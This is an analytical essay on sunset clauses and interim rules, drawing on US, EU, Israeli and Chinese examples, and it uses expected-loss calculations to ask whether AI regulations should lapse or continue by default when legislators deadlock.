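Some rules sound temporary but have no end date. US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it. If they have good cause, such as an emergency, they can issue an "interim final rule" and invite comments after it takes effect. The rule stays in force until the agency changes or withdraws it.

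The Government Accountability Office examined a sample of major rules that agencies had issued between 2003 and 2010 without first proposing them. The agencies asked for comments on 77 of these rules, but for 26 of them they never published a follow-up rule or otherwise responded. About a third of the 77 therefore remained as first written, and others may have stayed almost unchanged after the agency responded.

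Two American rules on AI chips show that the label "interim" is a poor guide to how long a rule will last. The Commerce Department issued its October 2022 controls on chip exports to China as an interim final rule, and has since amended and expanded them. The January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips was also an interim final rule. Two days before companies had to comply with it, a new administration announced that it would abandon the rule.

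China's main rules for chatbots and image generators are called the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and have no expiry date. "Interim" here signals that the regulators expect to revise the rules as they learn more. If they never do, the measures stay in force by default, just as a permanent law would. One older example in Chinese law is the "interim" regulations on value-added tax, which applied from the start of 1994 until a permanent tax law replaced them in January 2026.

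Such rules had no end date, so they don't count as temporary measures that became permanent. Their name may still have made them easier to accept.

### Why some measures persist

One explanation is that companies buy equipment and hire staff under a temporary rule, so they have a lot to lose when it expires. This is plausible, but a short permission may prevent the investment that would have protected it, while a long one gives that investment time to build up. The US tax credit for wind power expired at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, and Congress brought it back each time. According to industry figures, new installations fell by between 73% and 93% in the years that followed those expiries, evidently because investors took the end dates seriously enough to wait.

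Measures may also survive because their beneficiaries are well organised, as already suggested for the French cameras. Tax credits test this explanation better than the camera cases did. The companies that claimed the research credit lobbied for it together for decades and eventually got it made permanent. In 2021 Congress temporarily increased the tax credit for children, and tens of millions of families received monthly payments. These families had no comparable lobby, and the increase lapsed after one year. But the increase also cost roughly ten times as much per year as the research credit, which could explain the difference by itself.

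Fear of blame may matter most for security laws. Legislators risk being blamed for the next attack if they end a surveillance power, but hardly anyone blames them for keeping one that proves useless. This would explain why Congress kept renewing the unused lone-wolf power, but not why it let that power lapse in 2020 or Section 702 lapse in 2026. Savings clauses probably made both lapses less frightening.

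The explanation with the most direct evidence is that people approve an existing measure more readily than a new one. In 2016 Motsenok and colleagues asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis about a policy that let the security service use physical force in interrogations. The researchers told some of them that the policy was new and others that it had already been in effect for six months to five years.

Of those who thought the policy was new, 59.2% approved it, while 74.8% of those who thought it already existed were willing to extend it. The policy's supposed age made no significant difference, so even six months was enough to raise support. Respondents were told nothing about whether the policy worked, although some may have assumed that it wouldn't be up for extension if it had failed.

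Making the policy temporary won over fewer people than the theory predicts. When each respondent saw only one version of the new policy, 60.2% approved the temporary version and 55.0% the permanent one, a difference that could easily be chance. But about 11% of those who refused a proposal accepted a shorter-lasting version when the researchers then offered one.

In a separate experiment with 395 people, respondents could choose between rejection, several temporary periods and permanent approval:

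| Choice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reject | 38.7% |
| Approve temporarily | 43.8% |
| Approve permanently | 17.5% |

Motsenok and colleagues see a slippery slope, in which people accept a temporary measure as a compromise and later find it easier to extend. That is a fair reading, but the table also supports one more favourable to temporary measures. More than half of the respondents in the other experiments approved the policy when they saw only a permanent version, whereas only 17.5% chose permanence when shorter options were available. The temporary option seems to have attracted many people who would otherwise have approved a permanent policy. Whether offering it leads to more or less of the policy in the long run depends on how often renewal succeeds.

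The respondents were also members of the public answering a questionnaire. Legislators face lobbyists, party leaders and a crowded calendar, which could make the effect larger or smaller. There is some sign of the effect in real parliaments. *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020) quotes the Israeli legal scholar Bar-Siman-Tov, who found cases in which members of the Knesset said openly that they would oppose a law if it were permanent but would support it as a temporary one. He adds that members sometimes receive the evidence on a law only on the morning they debate its extension. France extended its camera experiment without waiting for the second evaluation.

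### Measures that ended

The best-known American counterexample is the assault-weapons ban, which covered certain semi-automatic rifles and large magazines. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and it expired on 13 September 2004. President Bush had said he would sign a renewal, and in March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add one to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby then turned against the whole bill, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8.

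This ban lapsed even though a majority of the Senate supported it and the president was willing to sign a renewal. Its opponents were well organised and, like the Californian police, only had to block the renewal. The end date also meant that members of the House did not have to vote on the ban.

Another example is the law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials. Congress passed it in 1978 and renewed it several times, though it lapsed for about a year and a half from the end of 1992. It expired for good in 1999. By then both parties had seen a counsel pursue their own president, Republicans in the Iran-Contra affair and Democrats in the investigations of Bill Clinton, and few members of Congress wanted to renew the law. The end date worked roughly as supporters of end dates would hope, because legislators let the law expire after they had experience of it.

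### The measures nobody remembers

Most of this evidence is flawed mainly because it starts with measures that survived, or at least became famous. The Israel Democracy Institute, for instance, has compared the use of emergencies in countries including India under Narendra Modi and Hungary under Viktor Orbán. Such work can show how a government abuses emergency powers but not how often, because these countries attracted attention for the decline of their democracies.

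Even an accurate count can overstate how often temporary measures last if it covers only those in force on a given day. Suppose a parliament passes ten temporary laws every year. Eight expire on schedule after two years, and legislators keep renewing the other two for 30 years. After 30 years, there will be 16 short-lived laws in force at any time (eight a year for two years) and 60 long-lived ones (two a year for 30 years). The long-lived laws will make up 79% of the temporary laws in force, although only 20% of the temporary laws passed each year are renewed.

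This problem affects both the count of 51 American national emergencies in force and the Congressional Budget Office's list, because an authorisation that expired in 1980 can stay on the list indefinitely. To avoid it, researchers have to take every temporary law a legislature passed and follow each one to its end.

Most of the temporary laws in Bar-Siman-Tov's study of the Knesset, *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018), had expired. The paper notes that research on the actual use of temporary laws is scarce. Bar-Siman-Tov's summary of the study, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (2017), reports that temporary laws rose from 3.49% of all legislation in the first Knesset (1949–1951) to 15.41% in the nineteenth, which ended in 2015.

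Israel has some of the most notorious examples of temporary measures that lasted, but they were not typical of the laws in Bar-Siman-Tov's study. They include the emergency of 1948 and a "temporary" levy for local security, which one member of the Knesset cited as proof that "the temporary has become the permanent". In 2020 the government got 21 days' permission to track the phones of people exposed to Covid-19, and the Knesset later extended it into the following year.

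This result has limits. Some laws expire because their task is finished. For example, Israel's first temporary law, from 1949, only let the speaker of the Knesset stand in for the president during a trip abroad. An expired law may also have a near-identical successor, as in India, and counting it as ended would overstate how often temporary measures end. Kotler Hadari reports that in 68 of the Israeli laws, legislators worded the time limit in a way that left the law's duration unclear. Israel is also a small country with unstable coalitions, so the result may not apply to the United States or the EU.

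At most, the evidence supports the claim that an end date often fails to end a policy that the government or an organised group wants to keep, especially if renewal is easy or the money continues anyway. It doesn't support the saying that nothing is as permanent as a temporary measure. In the one legislature with a broad count, a minority of temporary measures fit this pattern, but they include many of the most important ones. Rules on surveillance and on powerful AI systems are more likely to be among them than a law about the president's travel.

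## What the cases share, and how to choose a default for an AI rule

Whether a temporary rule survives its end date depends heavily on what holds without a renewal and on who can block one. The main cases differ on both points:

| Case | Type of rule | If nobody acted | Who had to act, and by what majority | Savings clause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU message scanning, 2026 | Permission | Scanning became unlawful | In March, the Council and a majority of votes cast in Parliament; in July, the opponents, with 360 votes | No | Lapsed for almost four months, then returned until 2028 |
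| EU high-risk AI duties, 2026 | Duty with a start date | Duties began | The Council and a majority of votes cast in Parliament | Not relevant | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
| Colorado AI Act, 2025–26 | Duty with a start date | Duties began | Majorities in both chambers, and the governor | Not relevant | Postponed, then replaced by a weaker law |
| French camera analysis, 2025 | Permission | Use became unlawful | A majority in parliament, through a bill on a related subject | No | Lapsed for almost a year, then returned and expanded |
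| Californian body cameras, 2023 | Ban | Use became lawful | Majorities in both chambers, and the governor | No | Lapsed |
| Italian facial recognition, 2023 | Ban | Ban ended | A majority in parliament | No | Extended to the end of 2025 |
| US foreign surveillance (Section 702), 2026 | Permission | No new yearly certifications | The House, usually 60 senators, and the president | Yes, for up to a year | Lapsed, but surveillance can continue until March 2027 |
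| US cyber information sharing, 2025–26 | Legal protection | Sharing stayed lawful but lost its protection | The same | Only for past actions | Lapsed twice, renewed retroactively |
| US export controls, 1994–2018 | Restriction | Controls ended unless the president declared an emergency | Congress for the statute; the president alone for the emergency | Emergency powers had the same effect | Statute lapsed, controls continued |
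| US internet taxes, 1998–2016 | Preemption | States could tax | The House, usually 60 senators, and the president | No | Lapsed twice, then became permanent |
| US hazardous waste, 1990 | Deadline for an agency | Total ban on land disposal | The agency alone | Extra time where treatment plants were lacking | Agency met the deadline |

Eight of these rules had an end date, and all but the Italian ban lapsed at least once. But only the Californian ban disappeared without a successor or substitute. These are contested cases, so the proportions are weak evidence about temporary laws in general.

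Most of the laws that lapsed had support, but people with a veto disagreed about the terms or wanted something else in return. Parliament and the Council each wanted some form of scanning to continue, and hardly anyone opposed the cyber law. For the two laws with start dates, the default did not hold because large majorities preferred almost any change to the date in force. A default seems to hold when at least one person or body with a veto finds it acceptable.

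Lapses also tended to last longer when something softened their effects. Presidents used emergency powers to replace the export statute for about 23 years in total, and Section 702 has been lapsed for almost six months. Congress ended the first gap in the cyber law after six weeks and the second after four days. The French gap is an exception, since it lasted almost a year with nothing to soften its effects.

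An evaluation does not appear to have determined whether the rule survived in any of these cases, which counts against the main argument for expiry dates.

### The case for expiry dates

Supporters of expiry dates want those who would keep a rule to show that it works. Legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) say in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that a sunset clause "flips the burden of proof". They worry that legislators will write today's assumptions about AI into laws that are hard to remove, and they point to bills in California and New York that used computing power to identify the largest models. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross such a threshold, and under a permanent law somebody has to win a vote to raise it.

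Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* describes American rules that require the driver of a stopped lorry to put warning triangles on the road. A driverless lorry has nobody to do this, so its owner might have to pay someone to ride along. Warning lights on the vehicle could do the same job, but regulators have not approved the change.

Gersen recounts an early version of this argument in the first US Congress, which debated whether a law on import duties should expire. Some members thought an end date was unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal.

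Gersen also argues that a legislature that decides in two stages has at least as much information the second time, so it is more likely to correct a mistake. The benefit is largest when the first decision is very uncertain. Public fear may also fade after a shocking event, and an end date then limits how long an overreaction lasts. Gersen therefore favours temporary laws as the normal response to newly recognised risks, which would include many AI risks.

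### Does the burden of proof really shift?

A party with the burden of proof in court has to persuade a judge, who must decide on the evidence, whereas supporters of a rule in a legislature have to find enough votes. They can fail despite excellent evidence because a committee chair won't schedule a vote, or succeed without any evidence because the renewal is part of a spending bill.

*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) cites the judge Guido Calabresi's objection that expiry dates transfer the advantage of inertia to opponents of regulation. Laws that still do good may end along with the bad ones. Frazier would address this by setting the criteria for renewal in advance and having independent researchers, for instance at law schools, assess the law against them. This would bring the process closer to a real burden of proof, although legislators could still ignore the assessment.

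Dickinson and Frazier have restrictions on AI developers in mind, but anyone who supports expiry dates on principle should also want them for surveillance permissions, where the burden falls on the police.

### Does knowledge improve?

People will probably know more about AI in three years, but they may not know much more about the rule itself, because companies behave differently when they expect a rule to end. Kysar notes that taxpayers rush to use a temporary tax cut, which makes a permanent one look more effective than it would be. Companies may also put off expensive changes under a temporary environmental rule. Similarly, an AI audit requirement could look useless after three years because few developers had invested in meeting it.

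Kysar also points out that legislators can learn from experience and amend a permanent law. Her example is the US ban on visits by foreigners with HIV, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and removed in 2008, after a new scientific consensus had formed. Fifteen years is a long time to keep a harmful rule, so the example arguably supports temporary laws instead.

Her reply on public fear is stronger. People can react too little as well as too much, because they tolerate hazards they already live with and give more weight to immediate costs than to later harm. Lawmakers took decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If they are underreacting to AI, an expiry date could remove the little protection they have passed. Nobody has shown whether underreaction or overreaction is the stronger tendency for AI.

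Gersen and Kysar disagree less than they seem to. Kysar recommends a general presumption against temporary laws but weakens it for emergencies and experiments, and her strongest objections concern tax laws that expire only to satisfy budget rules. Both could accept a temporary AI rule that legislators adopt as a genuine experiment, with a plan for measuring the result.

### What can go wrong at renewal

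The most serious practical objection to an expiry date is that the renewal vote may be about something other than the rule, as the cases of Section 702, the cyber law and the Texas licensing boards show. An expiry date lets anyone with a veto withhold renewal, even if they have no complaint about the rule.

It also creates work for lobbyists. Kysar cites official lists showing that 18 US tax provisions were due to expire in 1990 and 69 in 2010. A lobbyist she quotes said that with temporary provisions, "you always have someone who will help pay the mortgage". The lobbyist promises to fight for a permanent extension and wins one year, and the grateful client hires the lobbyist again. Legislators can also threaten to repeal a permanent law, but that threat is weaker because repeal takes a vote in both houses.

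Gersen sees a benefit in these repeated meetings because a lobbyist who will need the legislator again has a reason to be honest. Kysar replies that the meetings may instead bring legislators too close to the industry. Both effects are plausible, but the second is a greater danger when only one side can afford to attend every renewal.

Companies may also wait for a rule to end. Suppose an auditing system costs a developer $5 million to build and saves it $2 million a year in penalties. The system is worth building if the rule has three years left, but if it has one year left, the system is worth building only if the chance of a three-year renewal is above 50%. An expiry date weakens rules that require a large investment more than rules that are cheap to follow, such as a duty to report incidents.

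Finally, legislators may not do the work. Frazier reports that nine US agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of reviews by 22 agencies found that the text changed in 90% of cases. Agencies may have chosen to review rules they already wanted to change, but the contrast suggests that the results depend more on who conducts a review than on whether the review is required.

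Dickinson and Frazier themselves doubt that American legislators will do enough for expiry dates to work well. They would leave most harms from AI to the courts, which can apply existing law on negligence, defective products and defamation. This matters for choosing a default because that general law still applies after an AI statute lapses. Someone injured by a defective robot could still sue its maker. But a lawsuit needs a victim who knows what happened, so liability is a poor substitute for a rule that makes developers report near misses.

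### A worked example

A calculation can show when a rule should continue if legislators can't agree. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a safety duty is necessary. If it is necessary but lapses, the loss is 10. If it is unnecessary but stays in force, the loss is 2.

If the duty continues, the expected loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If it lapses, the expected loss is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so continuing it is much better. Continuing remains better as long as the chance that the duty is necessary is above one sixth, so someone who thinks the duty is probably pointless might still sensibly keep it.

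That calculation assumes legislators are equally likely to deadlock under either default, but an expiry date is supposed to make them decide. Suppose they deadlock half the time if the duty continues by default, but only 5% of the time if it lapses by default. Suppose too that when they decide, they decide correctly and the loss is zero. The expected losses are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for continuation and 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 for lapse.

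The two defaults are now almost equal, and small changes in the assumptions reverse the result:

| Assumption changed | Loss if the duty continues by default | Loss if it lapses by default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Deadlock under lapse: 4% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Deadlock under lapse: 25% | 0.30 | 1.75 |
| Chance that the duty is necessary: 60% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the duty is necessary: 80% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
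| Loss from a missing duty: 100 | 0.30 | 3.50 |

A 5% chance of deadlock is probably too low. The US ban on internet taxes lapsed at two of its eight end dates, or 25%, and the cyber law has lapsed at two of its three. At rates like these, continuation is clearly the better default for this duty.

The length of a deadlock also matters. Suppose the losses in the example are yearly, a lapse lasts four months, and a deadlock under continuation leaves the law unchanged for four years. The expected loss is then about 0.58 with lapse as the default, even with a 25% chance of lapse, compared with 1.20 for continuation. This favours lapse, unless four months without the duty could do irreversible damage, as it might for a rule against releasing dangerous models.

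The assumption that legislators decide correctly favors expiry dates, because it counts every decision an expiry date forces as a good one. If legislators instead renew the old text without reading the evidence, an expiry date adds the risk of a lapse without improving decisions.

For a surveillance permission, many people would reverse the sizes of the two losses. Suppose keeping an unjustified permission causes a loss of 10, because it intrudes on millions of people, while ending a justified one causes a loss of 2. If the chance that the permission is justified is again 70%, the expected loss is 3 from continuation and 1.4 from lapse. The permission should continue by default only if that chance is above five sixths. Allowing for deadlock, the expected losses are 1.50 from continuation and 0.07 from lapse, which is a much larger ratio.

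A police chief might well reject these numbers and put the harm of losing a justified permission at 10, because an attack could follow. The result would then be the same as for the safety duty.

### Comparing the designs

A plain choice between continuation and lapse leaves out several options. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, studied an American subsidy that began as a fix for a temporary local problem and grew until it was extremely hard to repeal. She nevertheless concluded that well-designed expiry provisions can help legislators keep or discard laws on their merits. These are the main designs:

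| Design | If legislators deadlock | Best use | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation with a forced vote | The rule stays | Safety duties | Members approve it without reading the evidence |
| Lapse with a savings clause | The rule ends but existing approvals run on | Powers that officials need time to wind down | A long clause removes the pressure to decide |
| Fallback to a simpler standard | A basic version applies | Detailed technical duties | One side prefers the basic version and waits for it |
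| Start date tied to evidence | The rule waits until it passes a test | Rules that need standards or trained staff | Opponents delay the test |
| Staggered dates | Only one part is at risk at a time | Large laws with separate parts | One side gets its part renewed and stops bargaining |
| Rising majority | The rule ends unless support grows | Emergency powers | A small minority ends a measure that is still necessary |

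A forced vote keeps some of the benefits of an end date without the risk of a lapse. Gersen quotes Alexander Hamilton's defence of the constitutional rule that Congress can fund the army for only two years at a time. Hamilton expected the rule to make legislators deliberate and vote publicly, and to give the opposition a regular chance to warn the public. A law could achieve much of this by guaranteeing a vote on whether to keep, amend or repeal it, and by preventing committee chairs from blocking that vote. But the army would have run out of money without a vote, while members facing a forced vote lose nothing by quickly approving the old text.

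It also matters who can start the process. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* examined eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 and found that only the European Commission could initiate revisions to them. Schrepel would let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups trigger a review once a measurable threshold is passed. The Commission would still have to propose any change to the law, but it would find the problem harder to ignore.

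Lawmakers can address some of the worry about outdated rules without setting an end date. Arnold and Bernardo, in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, recommend periodic reviews and a competent body to update which models a law covers. This would address Dickinson and Frazier's concern about computing thresholds while keeping the rest of the law in force.

A savings clause works best if it covers a specific task, such as finishing an open investigation, and ends when an official could reasonably have completed it, unlike the clause that let Congress put off a decision on Section 702.

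In the worked example, falling back to a simpler standard does better than continuation. Suppose a full audit requirement expires but developers must still publish their own test results. If this basic duty prevents 60% of the harm and causes a loss of 0.5 when it is unnecessary, its expected loss is 2.95, compared with 7 for a complete lapse. Multiplying by a 5% chance of deadlock gives about 0.15, half the loss from continuation. The advantage disappears if the fallback raises the chance of deadlock to about 10%, which could easily happen because developers might prefer the basic duty and wait for it.

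Dickinson and Frazier propose that a rule should start only when the responsible agency can enforce it. Otherwise companies produce documents that nobody has the expertise to read. Frazier's example is California's privacy agency, which missed its deadlines for writing rules, so a court delayed their enforcement. He suggests the law could have taken effect only after the agency had hired a certain number of technical staff. But a legislature that dislikes the law could then block it by refusing to pay for the staff. Setting a latest possible start date, as the Commission proposed for the AI Act, limits this danger.

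Staggered expiration dates spread out the work. Legislators might review incident reporting one year and audits the next, instead of facing everything at once as Idaho's did in 2019. But if each side accepted one provision in exchange for another, those provisions should expire on the same date.

### Rising majorities

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that a state of emergency after a terrorist attack should need more support each time the legislature extends it. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Each further two-month extension would need 60%, then 70%, then 80% of the votes.

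Ackerman argued that a president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers carefully. Members who at first supported the emergency could also change their minds without looking weak on terrorism. To help them judge, Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and full access to government documents.

Ackerman preferred a rising majority to an absolute time limit. Poland's constitution, for example, allows an emergency to be extended only once, after which it must end even if the danger continues. He thought governments would then be tempted to break the law. With a rising majority, an emergency can last as long as nearly everyone agrees it should.

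This would be a poor design for a safety duty. If 65 of 100 legislators wanted to keep a ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons, the ban would survive the vote that requires 60% support and fail the one that requires 70%, even if the danger had not changed. The rising thresholds are also hard to put into an ordinary American statute, because a later Congress could pass a new law without them. A constitution could bind later legislatures, but few countries will amend theirs for AI rules.

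Rogers and Bisarya, who write on constitutional design, suggest involving the opposition without giving it a veto, and using timing rules to slow the government down. For example, a minority might be allowed to demand a public hearing or a month's delay before a surveillance power is renewed. This would do less to end unnecessary powers, but there would be no risk of ending a necessary one by accident.

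### Four kinds of AI rule

A duty to report serious AI incidents should normally continue by default. It costs developers fairly little, and information that goes unreported is hard to recover later. A forced vote every few years would give critics a chance to simplify the duty. If legislators insist on an end date, developers should still have to send the government a brief notice and keep the records after that date, and reports should still have legal protection. The duty can begin before the agency has all its experts, since old reports are still useful once someone can analyse them.

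The right default for a ban on a use of AI depends on the reason for the ban. If the technology makes too many mistakes, a simpler rule could replace the ban once independent tests show that the error rate has fallen below a stated level. An end date alone is a bad substitute for these tests, because accuracy may not have improved by then. If people object to the use even when the technology works perfectly, the ban should continue until legislators vote to repeal it.

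Continuing a rule can still cause large losses. A ban on AI in medical diagnosis, for example, might prevent some mistakes but also deny patients a tool that would have saved them. The loss from an unnecessary ban could then be as large as the loss from a missing one, which would raise the break-even probability from one sixth to one half.

Surveillance permissions are the strongest candidates for lapse by default. The agencies that use them are well placed to ask for a renewal, while most of the people under surveillance don't know they are being watched. A savings clause should cover open investigations for a few months but not new targets. Unlike under the French and EU laws, the evaluation should arrive at least six months before the end date, so that legislators have time to use it. If an attack during a lapse could be catastrophic, a narrower permission that requires a judge's approval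 for each target might be a better fallback than no permission.

Preemption is harder to classify because it restricts the states but frees the developers. The loss from a lapse depends on how good the states' own laws are. Federal preemption without federal duties should lapse by default, since otherwise nobody may be able to respond to a new danger. State legislators and others made this point about the ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025, warning in an open letter that it would stop states from acting "even if AI systems cause measurable harm" (quoted in ITPro's *A decade-long ban on AI laws is a “terrible idea”*).

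If preemption comes with strong federal duties, there is more to lose from a lapse, and continuation with a forced vote becomes easier to defend. Congress could also let states act on a particular danger if the federal agency has not addressed it within, say, six months of a serious incident. Developers would have less certainty, but they would also have a reason to want the agency to respond on time.

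### What evidence can settle

Researchers could estimate several of the numbers in the worked example, including how often legislators miss deadlines, how long lapses last and what companies do during them. The existing evidence suggests that evaluations should arrive early, that a forced vote should not depend on one committee chair, and that drafters should not assume an end date will produce a careful review. These conclusions apply whether one wants more AI regulation or less.

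The relative size of the losses is partly a value judgement. Call the loss from a missing rule *h* and the loss from an unnecessary one *c*. Leaving aside any effect on deadlock, a rule should continue by default if the chance that it is necessary is above

c / (h + c)

Someone who thinks losing a needed safety duty is five times as bad as keeping an unnecessary one will continue the duty by default if the chance that it is needed is above one sixth. If they instead think the innovation lost to an unnecessary duty is five times as bad, they will want that chance to be at least five sixths. Two people with these opposing views who both put the chance at 70% will choose opposite defaults, even though they agree about the evidence.

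Uncertainty alone isn't enough to choose a default. Dickinson and Frazier treat how little is known about AI as a reason not to regulate it yet, while a more cautious person could treat it as a reason to keep existing safeguards. Each view depends on which mistake would be harder to correct. A bad rule can last for decades after industries have adapted to it, but a model can't be recalled once its weights are public.

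Liberty can also be a reason either to keep a rule or to let it lapse. A ban on facial recognition restricts what companies and the police may do, but it protects people who want to walk down a street without being identified. Legislators who want the default to favour liberty therefore have to decide whose liberty they mean. Arnold and Bernardo suggest purpose clauses, which state what a law is for, as one way to keep its coverage up to date. Such a clause would also be a good place to record that decision for whoever votes on the renewal.
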